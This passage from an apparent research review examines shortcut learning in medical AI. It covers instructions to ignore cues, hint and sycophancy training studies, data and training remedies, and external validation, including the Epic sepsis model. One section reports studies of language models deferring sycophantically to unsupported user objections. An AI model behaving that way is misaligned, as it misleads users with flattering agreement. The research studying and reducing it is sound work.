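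The cases were written descriptions, so the models didn't have to find anything in an image. In a separate test, Shin pasted a yellow star onto chest images and asked the models to count pairs of ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models mentioned it 79 to 96 per cent of the time. The result suggests that the omissions are not limited to text, although the test used a star rather than a sign of disease.

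Shin also tested a second model as a remedy. GPT-4o mini wrote narrow reports on 24 cases and left out the dangerous finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original description and an instruction to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It flagged the missing finding in all 24 cases. On 24 similar cases with no emergency, it raised three false alerts, none of which involved an invented acute finding.

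A hospital could add the same check to an instruction to ignore a cue, but the second model would have to be limited to adding findings. If it could also revise the answer about the pneumothorax, it might bring back the reliance on the drain that the instruction was meant to prevent.

### Training models to resist hints

More evidence about lost information comes from training models to resist misleading hints, such as "I believe the answer is B". *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four methods that train a model to respond the same way with and without a hint. One method matches the words of the answer, two match different parts of the model's internal activity, and the fourth rewards the model for choosing the hinted option about as often as it would without the hint. The paper applies all four to two small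 models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,213 multiple-choice questions.

All four methods made the models follow wrong hints less often. To test the effect on correct hints, the researchers took questions that a model answered wrongly on its own and added a hint that named either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both kinds far less. The drop for correct hints was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones, so selectivity was close to zero.

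The effect of the training also depended on where the hint appeared. Every training prompt had the hint before the question. On new questions with the hint still there, the four methods removed 80 to 100 per cent of the tendency to follow wrong hints. When the hint came after the answer options, the two methods that match internal activity removed only 14 to 28 per cent. One method remained much more effective in Llama, but most of the models had learned something narrower than "don't trust unsupported hints".

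Gupta and colleagues attribute the lost influence of correct hints to the training goal, which a model can meet perfectly by ignoring every hint. In addition, about 80 per cent of the training hints were wrong. The researchers tried two versions of a method that took account of whether each hint was correct. Both preserved more of the influence of correct hints but reduced the influence of wrong ones less. Varying the positions of the training hints made the training work in more places, but did not make it distinguish between correct and wrong hints.

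A model that can't answer a question has little basis for telling a correct hint from a wrong one, so it is not surprising that both lost influence. A chest drain is an easier cue to use selectively, because the question can indicate whether the drain is relevant.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to resist unsupported objections from users, and tested each on four sets of questions. After answering a question, the model received either an unsupported objection or a reference note containing real evidence. The training worked in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, it also made the model less likely to correct a wrong answer when it received evidence, in at least one of two ways of presenting that evidence.

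On a fact-checking task, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gave in to objections 33 points less often but accepted valid corrections about 50 points less often. Training on both goals still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations. Training only to resist objections does not always cause this loss, since it improved the same Llama model at both on one set of factual questions.

These results apply to instructions only by analogy. Training changes a model's weights, and so its behaviour on every later prompt, whereas an instruction affects one prompt and can include an explanation of when a cue should count. None of the training examples contained such an explanation. The experiments make it plausible that suppressing a misleading cue will weaken a valid one, but we can't infer from them how large that loss would be under an instruction.

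### Instructions that also weaken good sources

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested instructions directly. The researchers gave models factual questions along with a claim about each answer, which they attributed either to the user or to a reliable source such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool. On half the questions, the model's first answer had been wrong and the claim was correct. The researchers then told the models not to defer too readily to the user, without mentioning any other source.

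The models followed the user less often, as intended, but they also followed the reliable sources less often. Across four commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, the two drops correlated at 0.87. Some of the drop in following sources was appropriate, because the source's claim was wrong on the other half of the questions. Even so, an instruction about one cue evidently changed how the models used another.

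The same instructions sometimes made two small models worse at ordinary questions that contained no such claim. The gentler instruction asked the model to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing, and the firmer one told it not to change its answer just because the user pushed back. MMLU is a broad set of academic questions, and TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions.

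| | Gave in to the user | MMLU accuracy | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no instruction | 57.4% | 57.0% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gentle | 21.8% | 35.9% | 37.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, firm | 43.2% | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no instruction | 51.3% | 67.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gentle | 48.3% | 57.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, firm | 43.6% | 52.4% | 20.4% |

In Qwen, the gentle instruction reduced deference by only 3 points but lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 17 points. These losses may be partly due to format, if the instructions led the models to hedge instead of giving a short answer. Accuracy on a harder version of MMLU barely fell in either model. Larger models may also lose less, but Shapira and colleagues report results on these ordinary tasks only for the two small models.

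### Whether a more precise instruction would help

These instructions may have been too blunt. A hospital could write: "If the question is whether an untreated patient has a pneumothorax, give no weight to the presence or absence of a chest drain. If the patient has had treatment, describe the drain and its position." Neither instruction in Shapira and colleagues' experiment told the models to keep trusting reliable sources, so a fuller one might have done less damage. A doctor could also ask for a work-up of the nodule and a warning about anything urgent, but none of Shin's three main instructions combined these requests.

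In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* and *CounterCount*, warning models about misleading features barely reduced performance on ordinary images. But both papers told models to rely on what was visible in the image, which is good advice for every question in those tests. Neither paper asked a model to use a cue for one question and ignore it for another.

A precise instruction also requires the model to identify which question it is answering. A request form may contain only "pneumothorax?" both before and after treatment. The drain may be the clearest sign that treatment has begun, so the model has to use the drain to determine how much weight to give it. This is possible in principle, but much harder than always ignoring the drain.

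The best evidence that a model can shift its reliance on request comes from Han, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *GUIDE*. They added small trainable components to models that handle images and other media, with each component assigned to one kind of evidence, such as actions, objects or background. The wording of the instruction controls how strongly each component contributes. To measure reliance on one kind of evidence, the researchers degraded it and recorded the change in the model's confidence:

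reliance = average of |log *p*(answer, original input) − log *p*(answer, degraded input)|

When instructed to ignore the background, the trained model became less sensitive to changes in it but stayed sensitive to the evidence it needed. On questions about everyday pictures, switching between an instruction to focus on meaning and one to focus on appearance changed the trained model's reliance by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.06 for prompting alone. The trained model still gave the same answer 93.8 per cent of the time. Prompting alone also had the weakest effect in the other two tasks that Han and colleagues compare in detail, recognising emotions and writing captions.

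Selective instructions can therefore work, at least in a model trained to follow them. A hospital could not add that training by rewriting a prompt, although a vendor might build it into a product. The everyday pictures also made the test easier, because several kinds of evidence often supported the same answer and the model could do without one of them. On a film with a faint pneumothorax and an obvious drain, a model that ignores the drain may have little other evidence to use. Nobody yet seems to have run a clinical experiment in which a model is told when to use a cue and when to ignore it, and is then tested on both.

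## Removing the cue through data and training

The builders of fixed classifiers could not instruct a network to ignore a cue, but they could edit its images, change the mix of training cases, or penalize reliance on the cue during training. If one of these remedies would have prevented a failure, it matters less that the network could not take instructions.

### Taking the cue out of the image

To mask or crop a cue, a developer finds it in each image, by hand or with software, and covers or deletes those pixels. The developer has to apply the same rule to every image, in training and in use, because a patch that appears only on films with letters can give the model as much information as the letters did. This happened with the black boxes on the fetal ultrasound images.

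This remedy fails when the cue affects the whole image. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to detect tumours in breast MRI slices. All the training slices with a tumour came from 1.5-tesla scanners, and all those without one came from 3-tesla scanners. People cannot tell 1.5-tesla slices from 3-tesla slices by eye. The networks were right on 99 per cent of held-out slices with the same link between tumour and magnet strength, but on only 52 and 55 per cent of slices from test patients without that link.

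Cropping the scans would not remove the magnet's effect, but hospitals record the magnet's strength. A developer can therefore label every scan by magnet strength without looking at the image, then train on a mix of scanners. Networks that Won and colleagues trained on randomly chosen patients classified 77 to 82 per cent of the same test slices correctly. This held even for their smallest random training set, which had fewer slices than the training set with the magnet shortcut.

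### Balancing the label across the cue

Balancing leaves the cue in the image but makes it useless for predicting the label. The developer records whether each training case contains the cue, counts the cases in each combination of disease and cue, and repeats cases from the rare combinations until the disease is equally common with and without the cue.

In the two-hospital example, 300 of 1,000 patients were sick at hospital A and 10 of 1,000 at hospital B. Raising B's rate to 30 per cent while keeping its 990 healthy patients requires about 424 sick cases, so each of the ten sick patients has to appear about 42 times. Recognising the hospital then no longer lowers the loss. But because the network trains on the same ten people repeatedly, it may memorise them instead of learning what the disease looks like.

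Balancing can still work very well. Müller and Berens trained networks to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection. They chose the training X-rays so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95 per cent of them, then tested the networks on X-rays where that link was reversed. The AUC was 0.46 after ordinary training, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.84 after balancing. Balancing the two sources also improved Tsue and colleagues' mammography model within each source.

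Resampling depends on having exceptions to repeat, in this case the 5 per cent of films where sex and diagnosis did not match. If every sick patient has the cue and no healthy patient does, as in the first covid-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt, there are no exceptions and the developer has to collect more data. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, also doubted that resampling would scale to many hospitals, especially where nobody knows in advance how common the disease is.

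### Giving more weight to the worst-served group

A developer can also change how much each case counts instead of repeating cases. Group distributionally robust optimization sorts the training cases by disease and cue, then adjusts the weights during training to give more weight to the group with the highest average loss. A simpler version weights each case by the inverse of its group's size.

Just Train Twice does not require developers to label the training cases for the cue. They train a network once, collect the cases it got wrong, and train again, giving those cases more weight. If the first network relied on chest drains, its mistakes should include many patients with a pneumothorax but no drain.

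*SpurCon* needs an expert to label only 40 images for the cue, 20 that contain it and 20 that don't. Software averages a pretrained network's representations of the images in each set, then labels every other image according to which average it resembles more. It then trains a small add-on that pulls together the representations of images with the same diagnosis. The pull is strongest when two images come from the same patient and differ only in the cue, such as X-rays taken before and after the insertion of a drain.

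The tests used X-rays, where the cue was any medical device, and skin images, where the cue was a ruler. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy across the combinations of disease and cue.

| | Pneumothorax: worst group | Pneumothorax: AUC | Melanoma: worst group | Melanoma: all images | Melanoma: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 35.6% | 0.690 | 0.0% | 98.2% | 0.863 |
| Inverse-size weights | 71.0% | 0.888 | 58.6% | 74.8% | 0.835 |
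| Just Train Twice | 57.3% | 0.787 | 51.0% | 91.4% | 0.872 |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 0.889 | 65.0% | 80.3% | 0.848 |

On the X-rays, simple weighting produced nearly all of the improvement, and the more elaborate method added 2 points. Weighting was possible because the training set included 246 films of a pneumothorax without a device, alongside 13,147 with one. Just Train Twice did worse, but it started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, while the other three methods started from one pretrained on medical images, so the comparison is uneven.

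The melanoma results are less impressive than the rise from 0 to 65 per cent suggests. Only 115 of the 6,345 test images showed a melanoma, so a model that called every lesion benign would be right 98.2 per cent of the time and would miss every melanoma, whether or not the image contained a ruler. The model with no remedy had exactly those scores, so its failure probably came more from the rarity of melanoma than from rulers. The weighted models flagged more lesions, but their AUC was slightly lower, so they were no better at telling melanomas from moles.

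Wrong cue labels also reduce accuracy. When the researchers corrupted a fifth of the inferred ruler labels, SpurCon's worst-group accuracy fell to 54.7 per cent, lower than simple weighting achieved with uncorrupted labels.

### Penalising reliance during training

A reliance penalty adds a cost for using the cue. Fel and colleagues use this general form:

total loss = task loss + λ × average of (influence of the cue on the output)²

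The influence is how much the output changes when only the cue changes. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

A small example shows why this can work even without exceptions in the training data. Suppose a model's log odds of pneumothorax are *a* × lung + *b* × drain, where "lung" is +1 if the film shows a collapsed lung and −1 if not, and "drain" is +1 or −1 in the same way. In training, the two always agree. The task loss then depends only on *a* + *b*, so it cannot favour one feature over the other. The influence of the drain is *b*. With λ = 0.1, the penalty settles the matter:

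| Weights | Task loss | Penalty | Total loss | Predicted probability for a sick patient without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 3 | 0.049 | 0.900 | 0.949 | 5% |
| *a* = 1.5, *b* = 1.5 | 0.049 | 0.225 | 0.274 | 50% |
| *a* = 3, *b* = 0 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.049 | 95% |

On real films, the sign in the lung is much fainter than the drain, so the task loss rises when the model stops using the drain. The developer has to choose λ to balance task loss against reliance on the drain.

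The developer also has to find the cue inside the network, which represents each film as a long list of numbers. Fel and colleagues subtract the average list for films without the cue from the average list for films with it. This gives a direction, and they penalise changes in the output along it. In their experiments with birds and backgrounds, penalising this direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for the direction that a trained detector used to recognise the background. When they trained the whole network, its representation of the background could shift to a direction that the penalty did not cover, so they had to recalculate the direction repeatedly.

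The chest X-ray experiment recreates the drain shortcut in its most extreme form. All 576 training patients with a pneumothorax had a drain, and none of the 576 without a pneumothorax did. The researchers froze a pretrained X-ray network and trained only a final layer on top of it. They tested the model on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3 per cent with ordinary training and 56.0 per cent when the same final layer was trained on balanced data.

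Fel and colleagues located the drain in two ways. One used 600 films with drain labels, 150 for each combination, to calculate the direction. The other used a language model in place of the labels:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features that people can often describe, produced 12,288 features.
2. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated films with a pneumothorax from films without one.
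3. For each feature, Claude Opus 5.5 saw the five films that activated it most, with the relevant areas highlighted, and scored from 0 to 10 how far it marked a spurious cue.
4. The researchers used the features that scored 8 or more to sort films into likely "cue" and "no cue" sets, and compared the two sets to find the directions to penalise.

They tried two prompts. In the first, they told Claude that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and asked for tubes and lines. In the second, they asked for anything that was not itself evidence of a pneumothorax, without mentioning drains. The results from the second prompt included drains too, along with heart-monitor leads, text on the film and image borders.

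With the labeled direction, both the penalties and methods that erase the direction from the representation closed most of the gap between 33.3 and 56.0 per cent. With Claude's features and either prompt, several penalties matched or exceeded 56.0 per cent. The best versions penalised several directions at once. Using eight directions instead of one also helped with the labeled films, so Claude's features did not necessarily identify the cue better than the labels did.

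The result is promising, but each group had only 25 patients, so one patient shifts a group's result by 4 percentage points and "exceeded" may mean very little. The method also still relied partly on drain labels. The 600 films sorted by Claude's features had already been balanced by drain, and the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by worst-group accuracy on another labeled set. Even 56 per cent is hardly better than chance. Balanced training removed much of the harm from the shortcut but left the classifier with little skill at detecting a pneumothorax.

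### Splitting disease and cue inside the network

Another group of methods changes what the network represents. In adversarial training, one classifier predicts the disease from the network's representation and a second tries to predict the cue from it. The network's weights change so that the first succeeds and the second fails:

total loss = disease loss − λ × cue loss

Another method divides the representation into two parts. In Müller and Berens's version, the model encodes each image as four numbers. The first two are trained to predict the disease and the other two the cue, with a penalty that grows with the statistical dependence between the pairs. Their measures of dependence included distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are independent, and mutual information, which has the same property but has to be estimated by training an extra network.

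The AUCs in the table come from test images where the link between cue and disease was reversed. The second task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina) in eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the cue. The middle column shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the numbers used to detect effusion. This was measured on test images where sex and effusion were not linked, and chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

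| Method | Effusion: AUC | Sex recovered from disease numbers | Drusen: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 |
| Balancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 |
| Splitting, distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 |
| Splitting, distance correlation, and balancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 |
| Splitting, mutual information | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 |

For effusion, adding splitting to balancing made a difference of only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. However, splitting removed most of the information about sex, which balancing alone left in place. For drusen, splitting helped more. The mutual-information version took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with balancing.

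Müller and Berens controlled one known cue at a time. Citing DeGrave and colleagues, they warn that a network can shift to another shortcut once a developer has dealt with the first. Schilling's team found something similar with knee X-rays.

### Working without a list of cues

In 2020, Jabbour and colleagues presented a method that did not require knowing which cue was misleading. They studied patients with acute respiratory failure and selected training X-rays so that all the patients with heart failure, and none of the others, were 63 or older. A model trained in the ordinary way on these X-rays had an AUC of 0.66 on test patients without that link between age and heart failure.

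As a remedy, they first pretrained the network on two large X-ray collections, then trained it to diagnose pneumonia from films where pneumonia was not linked to age. They then froze every layer except the last and trained that layer to detect heart failure on the skewed films. The AUC rose to 0.84. The final layer could only recombine features that had been useful for earlier tasks, and it was apparently not flexible enough to pick out age.

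The size of the gain is uncertain. The test set had only 111 patients, the confidence intervals run from 0.54 to 0.77 and from 0.73 to 0.92, and some of the improvement may come from the extra pretraining. The method also needs a related task that is mostly free of the same shortcut. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with an artificial cue, the amount of image blur. When they linked blur strongly to pneumonia as well, most of the protection disappeared unless the blur was hard to detect. A developer who doesn't know the cue will struggle to confirm that the related task is free of it.

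A more recent method for text describes a category of cue instead of a particular one. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, predicted death within 30 days of leaving hospital from 49,832 discharge notes. They were concerned that models would rely on templates, separators and other traces of how staff write notes. They used a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activity into features, and showed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the ten passages that activated each feature most. If Gemini classified a feature as a formatting or anonymisation artefact, unrelated to mortality, in three separate runs, they subtracted it from the model's activity during fine-tuning:

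new activity = old activity − sum of (strength of each artefact feature × its direction)

They also tried deleting the artefacts from the text, which is the equivalent of masking an image. These are the AUCs for two clinical language models, with the subtraction at two different depths:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | Features subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 |
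| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 |

Deletion raised the AUC nearly as much as subtraction in the first row, but lowered it in the other three. The choice of features evidently mattered, because subtracting the same number of mortality-related features made predictions worse.

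The subtracted features may not have been shortcuts. A shortcut raises the AUC on an internal test, so removing one should lower that AUC or leave it unchanged. Here it mostly rose, which suggests that the features were partly noise that the model had overfitted. Mu and Chen also tested the models on older notes, but these came from the same hospital, so their results don't show whether the method helps at other hospitals. No clinician checked Gemini's classifications.

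### What each remedy needs in advance

An instruction to ignore a cue usually has to name it, and most of the training remedies need that and more:

| Remedy | Must someone name the cue? | Cue labels | Cases where cue and disease disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking or cropping | Yes, and locate it | Its position in each image | Not needed |
| Balancing, group weights | Yes | Every training case, or about 40 to infer the rest | Needed |
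| Just Train Twice | No | None for training, some to choose settings | Needed |
| Reliance penalty | Yes, or describe spurious cues in general | A few hundred cases in the drain experiment | Not in the training set, but used to find the direction |
| Adversarial training, splitting | Yes | Every training case | A few |
| Features from another task | No | None | Not needed, but the other task must be free of the cue |
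| Subtracting artefact features | Only the category | None | Not needed |
| Instruction | Yes, or give a general warning | None, except to check it | Only to check it |

Most of these remedies, like instructions, therefore require someone to identify the cue first. If nobody suspected that missing view markers predicted cancer, nobody could have balanced the data for them. Just Train Twice and the method from Jabbour and colleagues could have helped with an unsuspected cue, though less reliably.

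Hospital, scanner, sex and age are usually recorded in a database, so a developer can balance the training data for them without knowing how they appear in an image. An instruction to ignore the scanner, however, requires the model to work out which features of the image come from it. Labels therefore give training methods an advantage over instructions for the diffuse cues that are hardest to describe in words.

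Instructions require the least preparation, but the evidence for them is weaker. Balancing raised an AUC from 0.46 to 0.84, whereas telling three models to ignore writing on pathology slides removed at most 7 per cent of the writing's effect. These results come from different models, tasks and measures, and nobody seems to have compared an instruction with balancing or a penalty on the same model and films.

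### Whether a rule enforced in training is an instruction

In the drain experiment, a person wrote in English that anything other than evidence of a pneumothorax was spurious, and a classifier ended up relying less on drains. One could call that statement a successful instruction, even though the classifier could not process text.

But Claude, not the classifier, read the words. Claude scored some features, and the training penalty then changed the classifier's weights. Telling a model to ignore a cue changes neither its weights nor the rest of its input. One way to distinguish the two methods is to change the words and see whether the answer on the next film changes. A promptable model's answer might change, but the penalised classifier's would not unless someone retrained it.

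A training penalty applies to every film unless the developer builds in a condition, whereas a doctor using a promptable model can ask it to ignore the drain on one film and describe its position on the next.

Fel and colleagues show that a classifier can be trained to rely on different features in different images. They trained a classifier of everyday pictures to recognise golf balls by the tee when one was visible, and otherwise by the ball. On pictures with a tee, covering the tee lowered the classifier's output by about 27 per cent, and covering the ball lowered it by about 7 per cent. On pictures without a tee, the classifier relied on the ball. But the network has to be able to tell from the image which feature to use. The film often doesn't show whether a doctor wants a first diagnosis or a check on treatment, and a fixed classifier has no other way to get that information.

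A rule enforced in training should therefore count as a training remedy, even if someone wrote it in words. The drain experiment supports the first premise of the argument, because it shows that a general description can be enough to find a cue that nobody has named. It does not support the third, that a model will rely less on a cue because a user tells it to. Han and colleagues' model counts as an instruction remedy because, although its developers trained it to respond to instructions about evidence, the user's words still determine what it relies on each time.

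## What external validation and deployment audits reveal

A hospital has no reason to tell a model to ignore chest drains until somebody suspects that the model relies on them. Once the hospital has given that instruction, a paired test can show whether it worked, because the cue is already known. To discover unknown problems, hospitals mostly depend on external validation before they adopt a model and on audits afterwards. Both can reveal that a model does worse than its developer reported, but they are much worse at identifying the cause, which a hospital needs to know to word an instruction.

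### What a fall at a new hospital can mean

Clinical prediction models usually lose some performance when used outside the hospitals where they were developed. Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, cites reviews in which the AUC commonly fell by 0.05 to 0.15 for deep-learning models in radiology and by about 0.04 to 0.10 for prediction models in intensive care. Vallée distinguishes three causes, which can occur together: shortcut learning, differences in patient mix or disease rates, and differences in hospitals' rules for assigning labels.

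A change in the mix of patients can greatly lower a model's AUC even when the model uses no shortcut. Suppose a model ranks a patient with a large pneumothorax above a healthy patient 95 per cent of the time, and a patient with a small one above a healthy patient 70 per cent of the time. At a hospital where 80 per cent of the pneumothoraces are large, its AUC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. At a hospital where only 20 per cent are large, it is 0.75, even though the model distinguishes each size of pneumothorax from healthy cases as well as it did at the first hospital. An instruction to ignore a cue would not prevent this fall, because no cue caused it.

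Now suppose that the 95 and 70 per cent apply to patients with and without a chest drain, because the model relies on drains. If 80 per cent of the pneumothorax films at both hospitals show a drain, the AUC is 0.90 at both. Because the hospitals share the shortcut, the AUC doesn't fall, and external validation would seem to confirm a model that still does badly on untreated patients. A model that predicts a low risk of death for asthmatic patients with pneumonia could pass the same test if the new hospital also sent those patients straight to intensive care.

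The rate of disease affects how far a doctor can trust an alarm, even though a change in that rate does not by itself change the AUC. If a model catches 90 per cent of sick patients and clears 90 per cent of healthy ones, 69 per cent of its alarms are correct where 20 per cent of patients are sick, but only 16 per cent are correct where 2 per cent are sick.

Labels are hard to compare between hospitals. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned test of a system that grades prostate cancer on biopsy slides. Pathologists often disagree about these grades, with agreement ranging from 0.30 to 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the system agrees less with the pathologists at a new laboratory, it may be misreading the slides, or those pathologists may grade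 differently. The protocol therefore has one experienced pathologist regrade a sample of slides from every laboratory.

Mulliqi and colleagues also distinguish "partly external" tests, where the laboratory is new but the scanner model appeared in development, from "fully external" tests, where both are new. If a system did well on partly external tests but badly on fully external ones, the scanner would be a possible cause. Few studies plan this kind of comparison. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, still describes validation at several outside sites as the exception in medical imaging.

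Researchers could attribute the failures of pneumonia and covid-19 classifiers to shortcuts with some confidence only because they did more than measure a drop in performance. They also varied the pneumonia rates in the pneumonia study and swapped letters between X-ray films in the covid-19 study.

### Estimating the fall without a second hospital

Many developers have no outside data to test on. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to estimate external performance from the training hospital's data alone. The study used 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, covering X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and discharge summaries.

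The researchers scrambled each case by shuffling the pixels of an X-ray, the time points of a heart tracing, or the words and letters of a summary. No expert could interpret the result. Shuffling preserved only the overall distribution of values, such as how many pixels are dark and how many are bright. They then trained a new model on the scrambled cases with their original labels. If only anatomy and meaning predicted the label, this model should have had an AUC of 0.5, but the average was 0.73.

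They treat everything above 0.5 as shortcut learning and subtract it from the ordinary internal result:

estimated external AUC = internal AUC − scrambled AUC + 0.5

These are some of their results, with small differences due to rounding:

| Task | Internal AUC | Scrambled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, trained in Boston, tested at Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
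| Chest X-rays, trained at Stanford, tested in Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Covid-19 on chest X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Interstitial lung disease on CT | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart disorders on heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Readmission from discharge summaries | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Average, all datasets | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the estimate was too low by 0.04, while the internal test was too high by 0.20. The estimate was closer than the internal test in 8 of 11 comparisons. Despite its small average error, the method was far off on electrocardiograms, where it predicted near-chance performance and the model did considerably better.

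Pooling training data from different hospitals did not reliably help. Adding the NIH films to the Boston ones left the internal AUC at 0.85 but lowered the AUC at Stanford from 0.73 to 0.69. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that the network may first identify the source of a film and then apply that source's shortcuts. They also mention a covid-19 model trained on data from 20 hospitals that generalised well to independent sites, so two hospitals may be too few.

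Some of the drops in the table may have causes other than shortcuts. The negative films in the covid-19 training data were normal, but the Toronto test set seems to have included anyone with a negative laboratory test. Many of those patients were probably ill with something else, which would make them harder for any model to distinguish from covid-19 patients. The readmission model was trained on Boston summaries written between 2001 and 2012 and externally tested on Toronto summaries from the first eight months of 2020. The change of country, the later decade and the pandemic could all affect who returns to hospital.

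The readmission model, a fine-tuned version of Google's BERT, is the only language model in the set, though in practice it was a fixed classifier. Its AUC of 0.63 on scrambled text suggests that hospital text can carry crude statistical traces, much as images do.

For someone who wants to write an instruction, the main weakness of the scrambling test is that it does not identify the cue to ignore. An AUC of 0.80 on scrambled films would give a hospital good reason to be suspicious, but it could reflect scanner contrast, a ruler or the size of the patients. Some of the signal may even be legitimate, since obesity raises the risk of an enlarged heart and also changes the brightness of a film. The test also misses any cue that depends only on position, because such a cue leaves the distribution unchanged. Finally, the model trained on scrambled films is not the one a hospital would buy, so its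 AUC measures what a network could learn from these traces rather than how much the original model relies on them.

### Corrections that held at the training hospital

A correction that works at one hospital may not work at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at MIT trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using various methods to remove shortcuts based on age, sex and race. For each disease, they measured a fairness gap, the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients that a network missed.

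Ordinary training left large gaps between patient groups. Miss rates for an enlarged heart, for example, differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Giving more weight to the worst-served group, or using adversarial training, could close this gap in Boston with little loss of AUC. However, the fairer networks sometimes gave less accurate probabilities for some groups than for others.

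The researchers then tested the networks on films from other hospitals. Networks with a high AUC in Boston tended to have a high AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere ranged from 0.98 (fluid around the lung and age) to −0.50 (pneumothorax and combined sex and race). It was only weakly positive in three combinations and negative in five, where the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair at the other hospitals.

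A fairness gap means that a model performs worse for some groups of patients, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. A model may do worse on older patients because they have other conditions that hide the disease, and a new hospital may have more such patients. Yang and colleagues found that networks that encoded more about patients' demographics had larger gaps, but they acknowledge that a network can encode race without using it.

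In their results, the networks that stayed fairest at other hospitals were often those that encoded the least demographic information. This may be because information a network has discarded cannot distort its predictions when circumstances change. An instruction to ignore age leaves that information in the model, so a successful test in Boston might not predict whether the instruction would work at Stanford. Nobody has shown that instructions fail in this way, but the results for training corrections are a reason to check.

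In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, told Trafton that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients, because a developer's assurances about fairness may not hold for those patients.

### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which recalculates a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record several times an hour.

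*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients had sepsis. An early warning is most valuable for patients whom doctors have overlooked, but the model gave few such warnings. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, Healthcare Innovation reported.

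Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers behind this audit, attributed the shortfall to how Epic had labelled sepsis cases. He said the company had identified them from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. An instruction to ignore a cue could not have corrected that, because the fault was in the label.

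*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether the model was picking up doctors' suspicions. The researchers used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score before a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

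| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

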